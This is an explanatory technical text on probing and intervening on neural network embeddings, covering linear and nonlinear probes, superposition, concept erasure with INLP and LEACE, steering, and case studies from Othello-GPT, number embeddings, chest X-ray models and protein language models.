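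A linear probe also fails when one category surrounds another. If category A fills a disc and category B forms a ring around it, distance from the centre separates them perfectly, but no straight line does. *DIRECTPROBE* (Zhou and Srikumar, 2021) proposes a way to detect such cases without training a probe. The method merges training examples with the same label into groups, as long as the regions spanned by groups with different labels don't overlap. If one group per category remains, flat boundaries can separate the categories. For 17 parts of speech, BERT's embeddings formed 17 groups and those of a related model, RoBERTa-large, formed 1,487. But a linear classifier correctly classified 99.97% of RoBERTa-large's training examples, so failing this strict test may not matter much in practice.

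Lee and colleagues list several nonlinear encodings in trained networks, including circles for the days of the week and the months of the year. A linear probe can still detect some categories arranged on a circle. If the twelve months are evenly spaced, a straight line can separate any single month, or the three months of summer, from the others, but it can't separate the months with 31 days from the rest, because the shorter months are interspersed among them around the circle.

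### Remainders in number embeddings

In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied the token embeddings of the numbers 0 to 999. They treated the embeddings as a signal that runs through the numbers in order, and used a Fourier transform to measure how strongly it repeats at each period. Every language model they examined had peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10, and so did older word embeddings. Even when the embeddings have a peak at period 10, a linear probe often can't recover the remainder after division by 10, which is the last digit.

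They prove this with embeddings that have a single coordinate:

e(n) = A · (n mod T) + B · ⌊n/T⌋.

For T = 10, the first term depends on the last digit and the second on the digits before it, so 347 lies at 7A + 34B. Let A be 1.

- If B is 0.005, every number ending in 7 lies between 7 and 7.5. The last digits form ten separate clusters, and a linear probe is 100% accurate.
- If B is 10, the embedding of 347 is 347. Along the line, the last digits run from 0 to 9 a hundred times.

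In one dimension, a linear probe for ten categories can divide the line into at most ten intervals, one per category. A run of ten digits that falls inside one interval gives one correct answer, and each of the nine boundaries between intervals can add at most one more. Across 100 runs, accuracy therefore cannot exceed (100 + 9)/1,000, or 10.9%.

The signal at period 10 is equally strong in both cases, because the second term has the same average for every last digit. But with B = 10, the neighbouring periods are just as strong, so the spectrum would have no peak. With an intermediate value, B = 5.5, the spectrum has a peak at period 10, with about three times the power of its neighbours, but no linear probe can exceed about 11% accuracy. Each number still has its own embedding, so no information is lost. A small nonlinear probe would also fail, because its boundary would have to cross the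 line hundreds of times.

To see when this happens in practice, Fu and colleagues trained several networks on the same 10 billion tokens of text. They report Cohen's κ, which rescales accuracy so that 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. For the last digit, κ was 85 for a transformer and about 0 for an LSTM, although the LSTM had the stronger signal at period 10. In the LSTM, numbers with the same last digit differed so much from each other that the ten groups overlapped. Adding residual connections, which pass each layer's input on alongside its output, raised the LSTM's κ to 39. (Some of the transformer's lead came from a different training algorithm. With the LSTM's algorithm, its κ was 72.)

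When the researchers replaced every number in the training text with a random one, keeping the overall frequencies, the peaks remained but κ fell to chance. The frequencies of the numbers are therefore enough to produce the peaks, but separable remainders depend on the contexts in which numbers occur. When they kept the numbers in order but moved them into unrelated text, κ was 29.

Training on arithmetic can also make remainders separable in a model's embeddings. Probes of a transformer that learned to add nine-digit numbers, split into three-digit tokens, had nearly perfect κ for remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10. Each token of the answer is a sum modulo 1,000, so the network had to learn remainders. When each number and each sum fitted in one token, the network did not have to learn remainders, and κ stayed near chance.

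The table shows κ for some of the pretrained models they tested.

| Model | Divided by 10 | By 3 | By 7 | By 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 99.9 | −3.5 | −9.4 | −6.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 99.8 | 34.3 | −7.1 | −2.9 |
| Mamba-2.8B | 99.9 | 99.4 | 5.7 | 30.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | 100.0 | 99.8 | −10.2 | 10.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 99.9 | 98.8 | 84.4 | 92.0 |

In all five models, a number's embedding identifies the number and therefore determines its remainder after division by 7. A linear probe can predict that remainder well only in DeepSeek-V3.

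### Othello-GPT

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing black and white pieces on 64 squares, and each move flips the opponent's pieces that it encloses. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small GPT model, Othello-GPT, on the moves of 20 million random games. Its input contained only the names of the squares played, not the state of the board. Its top prediction for the next move was still illegal just 0.01% of the time.

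The researchers then trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. At the best layer, the linear probes were wrong 20.4% of the time, compared with 26.7% for an untrained network and 47% for always guessing "empty". Probes with one hidden layer were wrong only 1.7% of the time on the trained network but about 25% on the untrained one, so they were not simply computing the board from the list of moves. Li and colleagues concluded that if the model represented the board, it did not do so in a simple linear form.

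The linear probes may have learned little about colour. Their error was 20–23%, depending on the layer. About 47% of squares were occupied, so a probe that recognised every empty square but guessed the colour of each occupied one at random would be wrong 23.5% of the time.

Nanda's *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* describes a neuron that responded to one arrangement of colours on odd moves and to the reverse on even moves. The model predicts moves for both players, and a legal move for black becomes legal for white if every piece changes colour. This suggested that the model tracks whose piece is on a square instead of the piece's colour. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) therefore relabelled the squares from the point of view of the player to move.

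| Probe | Labels | Accuracy, earliest layer | Accuracy, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | black, white, empty | 62.2% | 75.0% |
| One hidden layer | black, white, empty | 63.4% | 98.7% |
| Linear | mine, yours, empty | 90.9% | 99.6% |

The old labels created an XOR problem. A piece is black if it is the current player's and black is to move, or if it is the opponent's and white is to move. The direction that represents "black" on one move represents "white" on the next, so the two cancel when a probe trains on all moves. According to Nanda, a linear probe for colour trained only on odd-numbered or only on even-numbered moves was almost perfect. Nanda suspects that the nonlinear probes extracted whose turn it was and whose piece it was, then combined the two. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) also found the new labels easier to decode when comparing both sets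 on a separately trained model.

Nanda and colleagues also tested whether the model used the new categories. They shifted the embeddings along a probe's direction to turn one player's piece into the other's, then compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without the shift.

A failed probe may mean that the researcher's categories differ from the model's. Nanda and colleagues imagine a physics model with a neuron that stores the square of a distance. The neuron represents distance nonlinearly but squared distance linearly, and squared distance is the more natural quantity for calculating gravity.

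When a single probe fails, a researcher can train separate probes on subsets of the data, such as odd and even moves. If each of these succeeds, the form of the encoding depends on the property that divides the subsets. A researcher who tries many ways of relabelling the categories should test the best one again on new data, because it may have done well by chance.

### More features than dimensions

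A network may represent more features than its embeddings have dimensions, which researchers call superposition. If feature j has strength zⱼ and direction aⱼ, the embedding is Σⱼ zⱼaⱼ. A probe for feature i with weights bᵢ then computes

zᵢ(bᵢ·aᵢ) + Σ_{j≠i} zⱼ(bᵢ·aⱼ).

The second term is interference from the other features. When there are more features than dimensions, the probe's weights cannot in general be orthogonal to the directions of all the other features, but the interference stays small if few features are active at once.

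*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) distinguishes representing features linearly, as a sum of vectors, from decoding them linearly. Suppose there are m features and at most k are active at a time. To decode every possible combination with linear probes, the number of dimensions has to grow almost as fast as k². For nonlinear decoding, k log(m/k) dimensions are enough, up to a constant factor. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a million features, of which 100 are active. With the unknown constants set to 1, its estimates are about 920 dimensions for nonlinear decoding and 20,000 for linear decoding.

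A linear probe can fail to detect a feature even when the embeddings encode it. For example, three features might share two dimensions, with directions (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6). Only one is active at a time, with a strength of 1 or 2. The first feature produces embeddings at (1, 0) and (2, 0). The point (1.6, 0) lies between them and also halfway between (1.6, 1.2) and (1.6, −1.2), which belong to the other two features. No straight line can therefore separate the first feature from the others, but a nonlinear probe can do so by testing whether the second coordinate is zero.

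These are worst cases, and most inputs are easier. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (Vompa, 2026) proves that if feature directions are random, a number of dimensions proportional to k log m is enough for linear decoding to succeed with high probability on any given set of k active features. For a single probe, the typical interference from k features of strength 1 is about √(k/d), which is 0.16 with 100 active features in 4,096 dimensions. A probe with a cut-off of 0.5 then detects a feature of strength 1 with an error rate below 0.1%. For a feature of strength 0.1, even the best cut-off gives an error rate of about 37%. So superposition alone is unlikely to make a probe miss a strong feature in a wide model, but it could hide a weak one.

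Related features often occur together, and a probe can rely on such combinations. Barin-Pacela and colleagues show that a linear probe can classify the combinations in its training data perfectly and fail on new ones. In a simulation where they knew the features' true directions, a method that searched for the few active features in each embedding handled new combinations almost perfectly, but learning the directions from data was much harder.

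### Wrong layer, wrong token or lost in the average

A probe can fail because the network has not yet computed the category at the chosen layer, or no longer represents it in a form the probe can read. In Othello-GPT, the nonlinear probes' error fell from 11.3% after the first layer to 1.7% after the seventh, then rose to 4.6% after the eighth. Accuracy can also change within a layer. The first layer's attention step brings in information from earlier moves, and Nanda and colleagues' linear probe distinguished empty from occupied squares with 76.8% accuracy before that step and 98.9% after it.

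A probe can also fail because it uses the wrong token's vector. In a model that processes text from left to right, the vector for "bank" in "the bank of the river" cannot reflect the word "river". A probe for the meaning of "bank" would need the vector of "river" or a later token.

Mean pooling can remove the information a probe needs to detect a category. Goodfire's *Covariance-based Sequence Pooling* gives an example from biology, where some proteins bind to an RNA molecule only if a certain sequence motif lies inside an unpaired loop. Suppose one coordinate of the token vectors marks the motif and another marks the loop. If the motif is inside the loop, a sequence of four tokens might have the vectors (1, 1), (0, 0), (0, 0) and (0, 0). If it is outside, the vectors might be (1, 0), (0, 1), (0, 0) and (0, 0). Both sequences average to (0.25, 0.25), so no probe, linear or nonlinear, can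 distinguish them after pooling.

Covariance pooling keeps the missing information. If the T token vectors are the rows of a matrix X, it computes

C = (1/T) XᵀX.

Each entry of C is the product of two coordinates, averaged over the tokens. The entry for motif and loop is 0.25 when they coincide and 0 when they don't, so a linear probe on C can separate the two sequences. With 768-dimensional vectors, C has 589,824 entries, so a probe can easily overfit. Goodfire therefore projects the tokens to fewer dimensions with learned matrices L and R, and uses (1/T)(XL)ᵀ(XR) in place of C.

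In small-scale tests on a DNA model, this improved on mean pooling by 52.9% in R² for predicting measurements of genome activity and by 8.4% in AUROC for predicting gene function. A linear probe on C is a quadratic probe on the token vectors, so its success does not show that the category is linearly decodable from their average.

Averaging loses more information in some models than in others. Hara and colleagues scored pairs of Wikipedia texts from 0 to 1, with a high score meaning that the two texts have similar average embeddings but their token vectors are spread out differently. The mean score was 0.396 for BERT and 0.018 for GTE-base, a text encoder derived from BERT. Further training doesn't always lower the score. One encoder scored 0.313, compared with 0.242 for the model it came from.

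### Too little data or too much regularisation

Suppose two equally common categories have means two standard deviations apart in 768 dimensions, with equal, independent noise in every dimension. The best possible linear classifier is 84% accurate. A simple one that uses the difference between the training means would be about 63% accurate after 100 training examples, 77% after 1,000 and 83% after 10,000. If accuracy is still rising with the amount of training data, a low score is weak evidence about the embeddings. Accuracy can also vary by chance between training runs. On one task, Zhou and Srikumar found that the same classifier's accuracy varied by as much as 8%.

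Strong regularisation can make a probe fail on a category that it could otherwise read from the embeddings, especially when the embeddings have little variance, as those of untrained DINOv3 did. The remedy is to try penalties over several orders of magnitude and use the validation set to choose one. AUROC can help diagnose the problem, because a heavily penalised probe may give every example nearly the same probability but still rank the examples well.

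### Making a negative result informative

A positive control is a category that the embeddings are known to encode, tested with the same procedure. In Fu and colleagues' study, division by 10 can serve as a control for division by 7. The embeddings, examples and type of probe are the same, but in most models κ is almost 100 for division by 10 and near zero for division by 7. A coding error or a badly trained probe is therefore unlikely to explain the failure on division by 7. A good control has a similar number of examples and similar class proportions to the category under test. A very easy control, such as whether a text is in English or Chinese, shows only that the code runs.

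A probe can fail because it was trained on the wrong layer, so it helps to test several. If a nonlinear probe succeeds where a linear one fails, and it also passes the checks for memorising, the information is present but in a form the linear probe can't detect. If both fail, the embeddings may still encode the category in a form that neither can detect, like the last digit in the one-dimensional example.

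A report of a negative result should also state the smallest effect the experiment could have detected. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) apply this idea to comparisons between probes in *On the data requirements of probing*. They aim for a statistical power, the probability that a test detects a real difference, of at least 0.8. For two equally common categories and n independent test examples, a test at the 5% level has a power of 0.8 if the probe's true accuracy is about 1.4/√n above chance. That is 14 percentage points for 100 examples, 4.4 for 1,000 and 1.4 for 10,000.

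This calculation covers only the test set, and too little training data can hide much larger effects. In the 768-dimensional example, with 1,000 training and 1,000 test examples, the simple classifier reaches the necessary 54.4% only if the category means are about 0.64 standard deviations apart. The best possible linear classifier would be 63% accurate at that distance. So a score at chance would not rule out a category that the best linear classifier could decode with, say, 60% accuracy.

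With real embeddings, a researcher can estimate the limit by giving half of the examples an arbitrary label, adding a small vector in a random direction to those examples' embeddings, and running the whole procedure. Repeating this with different directions and sizes shows how large the difference between category means must be for the probe to find it in 80% of runs. The added signal is linear, so this test doesn't measure how well the procedure would detect a nonlinear pattern such as a ring or an XOR.

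## Does the model use the information that a probe finds?

A category can be linearly decodable even if no later layer uses it. For example, the next layer might give a weight of zero to the only coordinate that separates nouns from verbs. To test whether the model uses the category, researchers alter the embedding inside the network and measure the effect on the output.

### Properties that cannot help the task

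Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, asked whether models encode properties that are useless for their task. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They built a control dataset by keeping only the 69,652 of 392,702 training pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Tense is constant in this dataset, so it cannot help a model choose between the answers. They trained one copy of each model on the control dataset and another on equally many ordinary pairs, then probed both copies for past versus present tense. They repeated this for whether the subject was singular or plural, and again for the object.

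The table shows probe accuracy for an LSTM that reads each sentence in both directions and averages its word vectors. Chance is 50%.

| Property | Property constant in training | Ordinary training data |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.8% | 82.9% |
| Number of the subject | 78.8% | 79.5% |
| Number of the object | 75.5% | 76.1% |

The probes had a hidden layer, so these scores do not measure linear decodability. The control data were also imperfect, because the rule for identifying tense agreed with the probing labels only 89% of the time. Still, a model for which tense was almost useless encoded it as well as one that might have used it.

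Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors that the models started with. With random starting vectors and the full training data, probe accuracy for tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. But even without pretrained vectors, models trained on control data scored about the same as models trained on ordinary data (63.1% and 63.8%).

In another experiment, Ravichander and colleagues trained networks to tell whether two strings of letters began with the same letter. They inserted the letter "c" into a random half of the strings, where it did not affect the answer. Probes could still detect the "c" well above chance, though less well in smaller networks. Training leads a network to encode information that is useful for the task, but often does nothing to remove other information.

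### Erasing a category

*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tests whether a model uses a property by removing it from the embeddings. The first three steps of the procedure remove the property with iterative nullspace projection (INLP).

1. Train a linear probe for the property at one layer.
2. Remove the direction of its weights. For a weight vector w of length 1, this replaces each embedding x with x − (w·x)w. A property with several categories has several such directions.
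3. Train a new probe on the altered embeddings and remove its directions too. Continue until a new probe is at most one percentage point better than the majority baseline.
4. Run the rest of the network on the altered embeddings and measure the change in its output.
5. Remove the same number of random directions instead, to see how much damage any removal of that size would do.
6. Add the correct labels to the altered embeddings and retrain the layers that follow. If performance does not recover, the erasure has removed more than the property.

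Elazar and colleagues applied this to the last layer of BERT, just before it predicts words. The input was the whole sentence, including the word BERT had to predict, so its accuracy was 94% before any erasure.

| Property | Majority baseline | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after erasure | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 11.4% | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
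| Fine part of speech | 13.2% | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Coarse part of speech | 31.8% | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 86.1% | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 59.3% | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 58.5% | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes easily found where phrases end, but erasing that information did not hurt the model's performance. Erasing coarse part of speech lowered performance by 32 points, compared with about 4 for erasing random directions. The result for grammatical relations is much less informative because INLP removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and removing that many at random was nearly as damaging.

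Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no rank correlation with the effect of erasure (about 0.09 in size, p = 0.87). Six properties are too few to establish that the two are unrelated, since even a correlation of 0.8 would not have been significant. The result for phrase boundaries is better evidence that a decodable property can be unimportant to later layers.

That conclusion applies only to the last layer. In a separate test where BERT had to guess hidden words, erasing information about where phrases end mattered most at layer 6. The effect can also depend on the kind of word. In this test, erasing coarse part of speech from the last layer lowered accuracy on conjunctions from 78% to 4%, but accuracy on nouns fell only from 43% to 34%.

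### The classifier's direction and the difference between the means

INLP needs so many rounds partly because the best direction for classifying is usually not the direction in which the category means differ. Let Δμ be the difference between the means of two categories and Σ_W the covariance matrix within them. If both categories are normally distributed with this covariance, the best linear classifier has weights proportional to

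w = Σ_W⁻¹ Δμ.

Suppose the means differ by 2 on the first coordinate and not at all on the second. Within each category, both coordinates have variance 1 and their covariance is 0.9. Then Δμ is (2, 0), but the classifier's weight vector w is proportional to (1, −0.9). The second coordinate alone can't distinguish the categories, but subtracting 0.9 times it from the first removes most of the first coordinate's noise. For equally common categories, this raises accuracy from 84%, using the first coordinate alone, to 99%.

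Removing w leaves one dimension, on which the categories still differ. A new probe classifies 69% of examples correctly, so INLP has to remove that dimension too, which leaves nothing. Removing only the first coordinate would have made the category means equal in one step.

A researcher can recover the direction of Δμ from the weights. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, give the formula

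Σw = (1 + π(1 − π) Δμᵀ Σ_W⁻¹ Δμ) Δμ,

where Σ is the covariance of all the embeddings and π is the share of examples in one category. Everything in the brackets is a single number, so Σw points along Δμ. Looking only at the probe's weights can therefore be misleading. In the example, the large weight on the second coordinate doesn't mean that the category changes it.

### Smaller erasures

*LEACE* uses this relationship to erase a category with the smallest possible change to the embeddings. Equal category means prevent a linear probe from beating a constant prediction, as the earlier example of residualising on source showed. The paper proves the converse too: if no linear probe can do better than a constant one, the means must be equal. For two categories, its method reduces to

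r(x) = x − [w·(x − μ) / (w·Δμ)] Δμ,

where μ is the overall mean. The classifier's direction measures how much to subtract, and the subtraction is along the difference between the means. In the two-coordinate example, centred for simplicity, LEACE replaces the first coordinate with 0.9 times the second. This removes the category but preserves the noise that the coordinates share.

To erase 18 parts of speech from BERT's embeddings, LEACE removed 17 dimensions. INLP removed 360 over 20 rounds and still left a probe above the majority baseline. The choice of method also changed the conclusion about where part of speech matters. Erasing it hurt word prediction most at layer 6 with INLP, but at layer 11 with LEACE.

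Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of the amnesic probing experiments. They also tried mean projection, which removes the direction from the mean of each category to the mean of all the others. Word accuracy was 94.1% before erasure. The table shows word accuracy after each erasure, with the result of erasing equally many random directions in brackets.

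| Method | Grammatical relation | Fine part of speech | Coarse part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 8.7% (4.7%) | 14.6% (4.9%) | 73.0% (90.2%) |
| Mean projection | 79.5% (94.0%) | 65.4% (93.9%) | 86.9% (94.1%) |
| LEACE | 86.8% (93.7%) | 71.0% (94.0%) | 90.2% (94.0%) |

With INLP, random removal did more damage than targeted removal for two of the three properties, so those results are not evidence that the model uses those two properties. With the other methods, targeted removal always did more damage than random removal, and it did much less damage than INLP did. Erasing grammatical relations did 85 points of damage with INLP but only 7 with LEACE, so most of the damage with INLP came from removing other information.

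Erasing a category at one layer may not remove it from later layers, which can reconstruct it. When Elazar and colleagues erased coarse part of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers came within 6–13 points of their usual accuracy. *LEACE* therefore also tests erasure at every layer, fitting each eraser to embeddings that the previous erasures have changed. Erasing part of speech from LLaMA-7B in this way raised its prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while random erasure left it at 0.69. A cruder eraser raised the error to 3.24, worse than predicting tokens from their frequency alone (2.90).

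### Correlated features

Even a precise erasure method also removes information correlated with the category. In the chest X-rays that He and colleagues studied, 88% of images with a chest tube and 11% of images without one show a collapsed lung. Suppose a model encodes whether a lung is collapsed but nothing about tubes. The mean embeddings of images with and without a tube would still differ, by 0.88 − 0.11 = 0.77 times the difference between the mean embeddings of images with and without a collapsed lung. Erasing "tube" with LEACE would remove the direction of that difference. A linear output layer could then no longer detect collapsed lungs, and the model would appear to have been relying on tubes.

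Removing random directions would not reveal this mistake, because random directions are unlikely to be correlated with collapsed lungs. Restoring the tube labels might not reveal it either, because tubes predict collapsed lungs, so the labels would bring back some of the lost accuracy.

He and colleagues prove that linear erasure cannot avoid this conflict. If two yes-or-no labels are associated, an eraser that equalises the means for one label must either remove the linear signal for the other or leave the first readable within the other's categories. Their alternative equalises the mean embeddings of patients with and without tubes, separately for those who have a collapsed lung and those who don't. This avoided most of the loss in diagnostic performance that LEACE caused. Erasing only the differences within each diagnosis is also safer when testing whether a model uses the information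 that a probe finds.

A drop in performance after erasure shows that later layers depend on something in the erased directions, though not necessarily the category. If performance doesn't drop, the model may still use the category in another layer, at another token or in a nonlinear form.

Erasing a probe's direction at different tokens can help narrow down which information the model uses. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) gives models a description of objects in boxes followed by an operation, such as removing an object. It removes probe directions from the embeddings of the object and the box, one layer at a time. Only erasing the "removed" signal at the object's token changed the model's answers as predicted.

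### Steering

Steering adds a direction to the embeddings instead of removing one.

1. Choose a direction v of length 1, such as the probe's weights or the difference between the category means.
2. While the model runs, replace the embedding h with h + αv, where α sets the size of the step.
3. Measure whether the output moves toward the category, and whether a negative α moves it away.
4. Repeat with many random directions at the same α.
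5. Measure the effect on unrelated text.

If steering along v works and steering along random directions does not, later layers respond to movement along v in a way that fits the category. This doesn't show that the model uses that direction when nobody intervenes, because a large step can produce embeddings unlike any that occur naturally. If steering fails, the model may still use the category information, since the direction, layer or step size may be wrong.

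Random directions are a weak baseline. In 4,096 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of only about 0.016 with any given direction, so it overlaps little with the directions that most affect the output. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (Shafran and Geva, 2026) measured how strongly the outputs of four language models respond to small steps in different directions. The sensitivity was concentrated in the equivalent of 23–47 directions, depending on the model, and those directions varied with the context. Across 50 concepts, outputs were 37.6% more sensitive to probe directions than to random ones, and 26.4% more sensitive to mean-difference directions than to probe directions.

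Sadeghi and Becker compared directions more strictly, by giving them equal side effects. They adjusted the size of each step so that it changed the model's predictions on unrelated sentences by the same amount. They also tested a continuous range of directions,

w_λ ∝ (Σ_W + λI)⁻¹ Δμ.

With a small λ, this is close to the classifier's direction, and with a large λ it approaches the mean difference.

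In three language models, the best probes for truthfulness and sentiment had an AUROC of 0.96–0.98, compared with 0.60–0.89 for the mean difference. The best steering directions were always closer to the mean difference than the best probes were. For truthfulness, steering with the best probe changed the model's preference for true answers only 21–64% as much as steering with the mean difference did.

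For sentiment, steering along the best probe's direction worked about as well as steering along the mean difference, and a direction between the two worked 27–56% better than the mean difference. When the researchers estimated the directions from the same kind of text that they steered, this advantage disappeared in two models and shrank in the third.

The covariance formula explains why the two directions differ, but it doesn't prove that the mean difference steers better. That depends on what the later layers compute from h. A step along Δμ can move the average member of one category to the mean of the other, while a step along w also changes features in which the categories don't differ. But if the next layer computed w·h, a step along w would change the result more than an equally long step along Δμ.

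Shafran and Geva tried to make probes useful for both detection and steering by restricting them to directions that the output is sensitive to. This improved steering by 17–118%, depending on the model, and reduced detection accuracy by only 3%. They also found a reason steering can fail even along a good direction. As long as the text stayed fluent, about 94.5% of the added probability went to the 2.5% of tokens that were already most likely, so steering toward a concept has little effect if the context makes words for it very improbable.

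Several other studies report decodable categories that do not reliably steer the model. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a probe recovered a truth label perfectly, but adding the probe's direction at up to 8.6% of the embeddings' typical norm produced no consistent trend in how often the model answered truthfully. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tried seven ways of choosing a direction to make a model's answers correct. All seven changed the outputs, but none consistently improved success on new questions. These tests were small, and one had only 12 held-out tasks. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), steering could not correct a model's medical errors, although erasing the decodable signal lowered performance by 3.6 points. The paper concludes that the signal is entangled with the computation for the task,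 but a correlated feature could also explain the drop.

Steering works for some categories. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025), researchers changed one internal feature while a model translated sentences. This often changed the intended grammatical property, for instance by turning a feminine pronoun into a masculine one. The outputs of probes for other grammatical properties usually stayed the same, so the intervention was fairly specific.

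*Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) measures an intervention's completeness, meaning that it changes the target property, and its selectivity, meaning that it leaves other properties unchanged. (Hewitt and Liang use "selectivity" in a different sense.) Both measures use probes on the altered embeddings, so they show whether the intervention changed the embeddings as intended. Its effect on the model's output has to be measured separately.

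### Race and sex in chest X-ray models

An earlier study found that a patient's race could be decoded from networks trained to detect disease, and concluded that such networks probably use race in their decisions. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2021) examined whether the test justified this conclusion. The test is a linear probe on the last embedding before the output. It replaces a disease network's output layer and trains only the new layer to predict race.

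They applied it to a sample of 127,118 chest X-rays from CheXpert, a public collection, using four versions of the same network. The table shows the AUROC for distinguishing each group from the other two.

| Network's training | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease, all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Disease, White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Everyday photographs (ImageNet) | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
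| None (random weights) | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

Race was just as decodable from the network trained on photographs, which had not been trained on X-rays and so can't have learned to use race in diagnosis. Glocker and colleagues conclude that a positive result is necessary but not sufficient to show that a network uses the information. It may not even be necessary, because a network could use race in an earlier layer without race being linearly decodable from the last one.

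They then applied PCA to the embeddings of a test set resampled to balance race, age and the frequency of disease. In the network trained only on disease, the first component varied with disease, and the first four components showed no obvious pattern by sex or race. They also trained a network to predict disease, sex and race together. In that network, sex appeared in the first component, disease in the second, and race mostly in the third and fourth. Training on the extra labels made sex and race account for more of the variance in the embeddings.

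Glocker and colleagues took the different components as a sign that the network separated disease from sex and race. This is weak evidence, because principal components are always orthogonal and an output layer can combine several of them. The outputs are more relevant. In both networks, the disease scores showed no obvious pattern by sex or race, except for a slight shift for Black patients in the score for fluid around the lungs. Statistical tests also found a difference for Asian patients in the score for "no finding".

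The disease networks were also less likely to flag fluid in Black patients, even on the balanced test set. This could mean the networks use race, but errors in the original diagnoses could produce the same pattern. Glocker and colleagues found no strong evidence that the networks use race, but caution that visual inspection can miss weak associations. A more direct test would be to erase race from the last embedding, using balanced data to limit the effect of correlated features, and recompute the disease scores.

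### Which layer matters in a genomic model?

Removing inputs from a classifier can be mistaken for intervening on the model. Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Representative vs. Load-bearing Layers*, studied how two DNA models, NT-v2 and Evo 2, respond to 8,008 single-letter genetic variants. For each variant, they measured how far the embedding moved at each layer, giving one number per layer. They then compared how well each layer's number classified the variants by itself with how much worse a classifier using all the numbers performed without that number.

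The layers with the highest AUROC on their own were in the middle of both models, but the joint classifier depended most on a fairly early layer in NT-v2 and a late one in Evo 2. Redundancy between layers can produce this difference. If two neighbouring layers give almost the same number, the classifier can do without either one, however informative it is. A less accurate layer can matter more if no other layer supplies its information.

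However, the joint classifier is separate from both DNA models. Leaving out a layer's number changes the classifier's input but not the model's embeddings or outputs. The experiment therefore shows which layers are useful to the classifier. To find out which layers the model depends on, Cho and colleagues would have to alter the embedding at one layer, run the remaining layers and measure the change in the model's own predictions.

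## How is a controlled test carried out from start to finish?

*Viral Proteins Reveal Geometry of Protein Language Models* (June 2026) combines many of the checks described so far. Bigot, Bhasin and colleagues tested whether protein language models encode the difference between viral and cellular proteins. They used 13 models from the ESM family, with 8 million to 98 billion parameters. For each protein, they averaged the final-layer vectors of its amino acids, leaving out the sequence's start and end markers.

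### Perplexity as a confound

ESM models learn by predicting hidden amino acids, mostly in proteins from cellular organisms. Their training database, UniRef50, groups similar sequences into clusters. Bigot and colleagues counted 46.3 million cellular clusters and about 390,000 viral ones, a ratio of 119 to 1. A model may therefore predict viral proteins badly. If its embeddings reflect how well it predicts a sequence, they could separate viral from cellular proteins without representing anything specific to viruses.

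To measure prediction difficulty, the researchers hid a random 15% of each protein's amino acids and calculated the model's perplexity,

PPL = exp(−(1/|M|) Σ_{i∈M} log pᵢ),

where M is the set of hidden positions and pᵢ is the probability that the model gives to the correct amino acid at position i. A perplexity of 1 means that the model is certain and correct everywhere. A perplexity of 20 is what it would get by giving all 20 amino acids equal probability. The researchers averaged the result over three random choices of hidden positions. For ESMC-600M, a model with 600 million parameters, the median was 3.2 for cellular proteins and 15.3 for proteins of human viruses.

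### The first principal component

For PCA, Bigot and colleagues combined 42,576 cellular proteins, 8,814 viral proteins and about 15,400 artificial sequences. The artificial sequences were either cellular or viral proteins with their amino acids shuffled, or random strings in which every amino acid was equally likely. Shuffling preserves a protein's length and composition, so any difference between the original and shuffled embeddings must come from the order of the amino acids.

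In ESMC-600M, the first component explained 73.1% of the variance and had a rank correlation of 0.961 with perplexity. Cellular proteins were at one end, shuffled and random sequences at the other, and viral proteins in between. The separation between viral and cellular proteins therefore largely reflects how well the model predicts them. Without the perplexity scores, a researcher could easily have mistaken this component for one that represents viruses.

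A high correlation across all the groups could arise just because the groups have different averages. To check for this, the researchers repeated PCA within each group. The table gives the absolute values of some of the resulting correlations.

| Sequences in the PCA | First component's share of variance | Rank correlation with perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| All, including artificial ones | 73.1% | 0.96 |
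| Cellular only | 36.8% | 0.91 |
| Viral only | 56.6% | 0.89 |
| Human viruses only | 50.0% | 0.83 |
| Shuffled cellular | 19.6% | 0.11 |
| Random | 34.4% | 0.03 |

The correlation was at least 0.83 in all ten natural groups, so differences between the groups do not explain the correlation. Bigot and colleagues take the low correlation for random sequences as evidence that PCA does not produce the pattern automatically. This is weaker evidence, because perplexity probably varies much less among random sequences than among real proteins, which would lower the correlation anyway.

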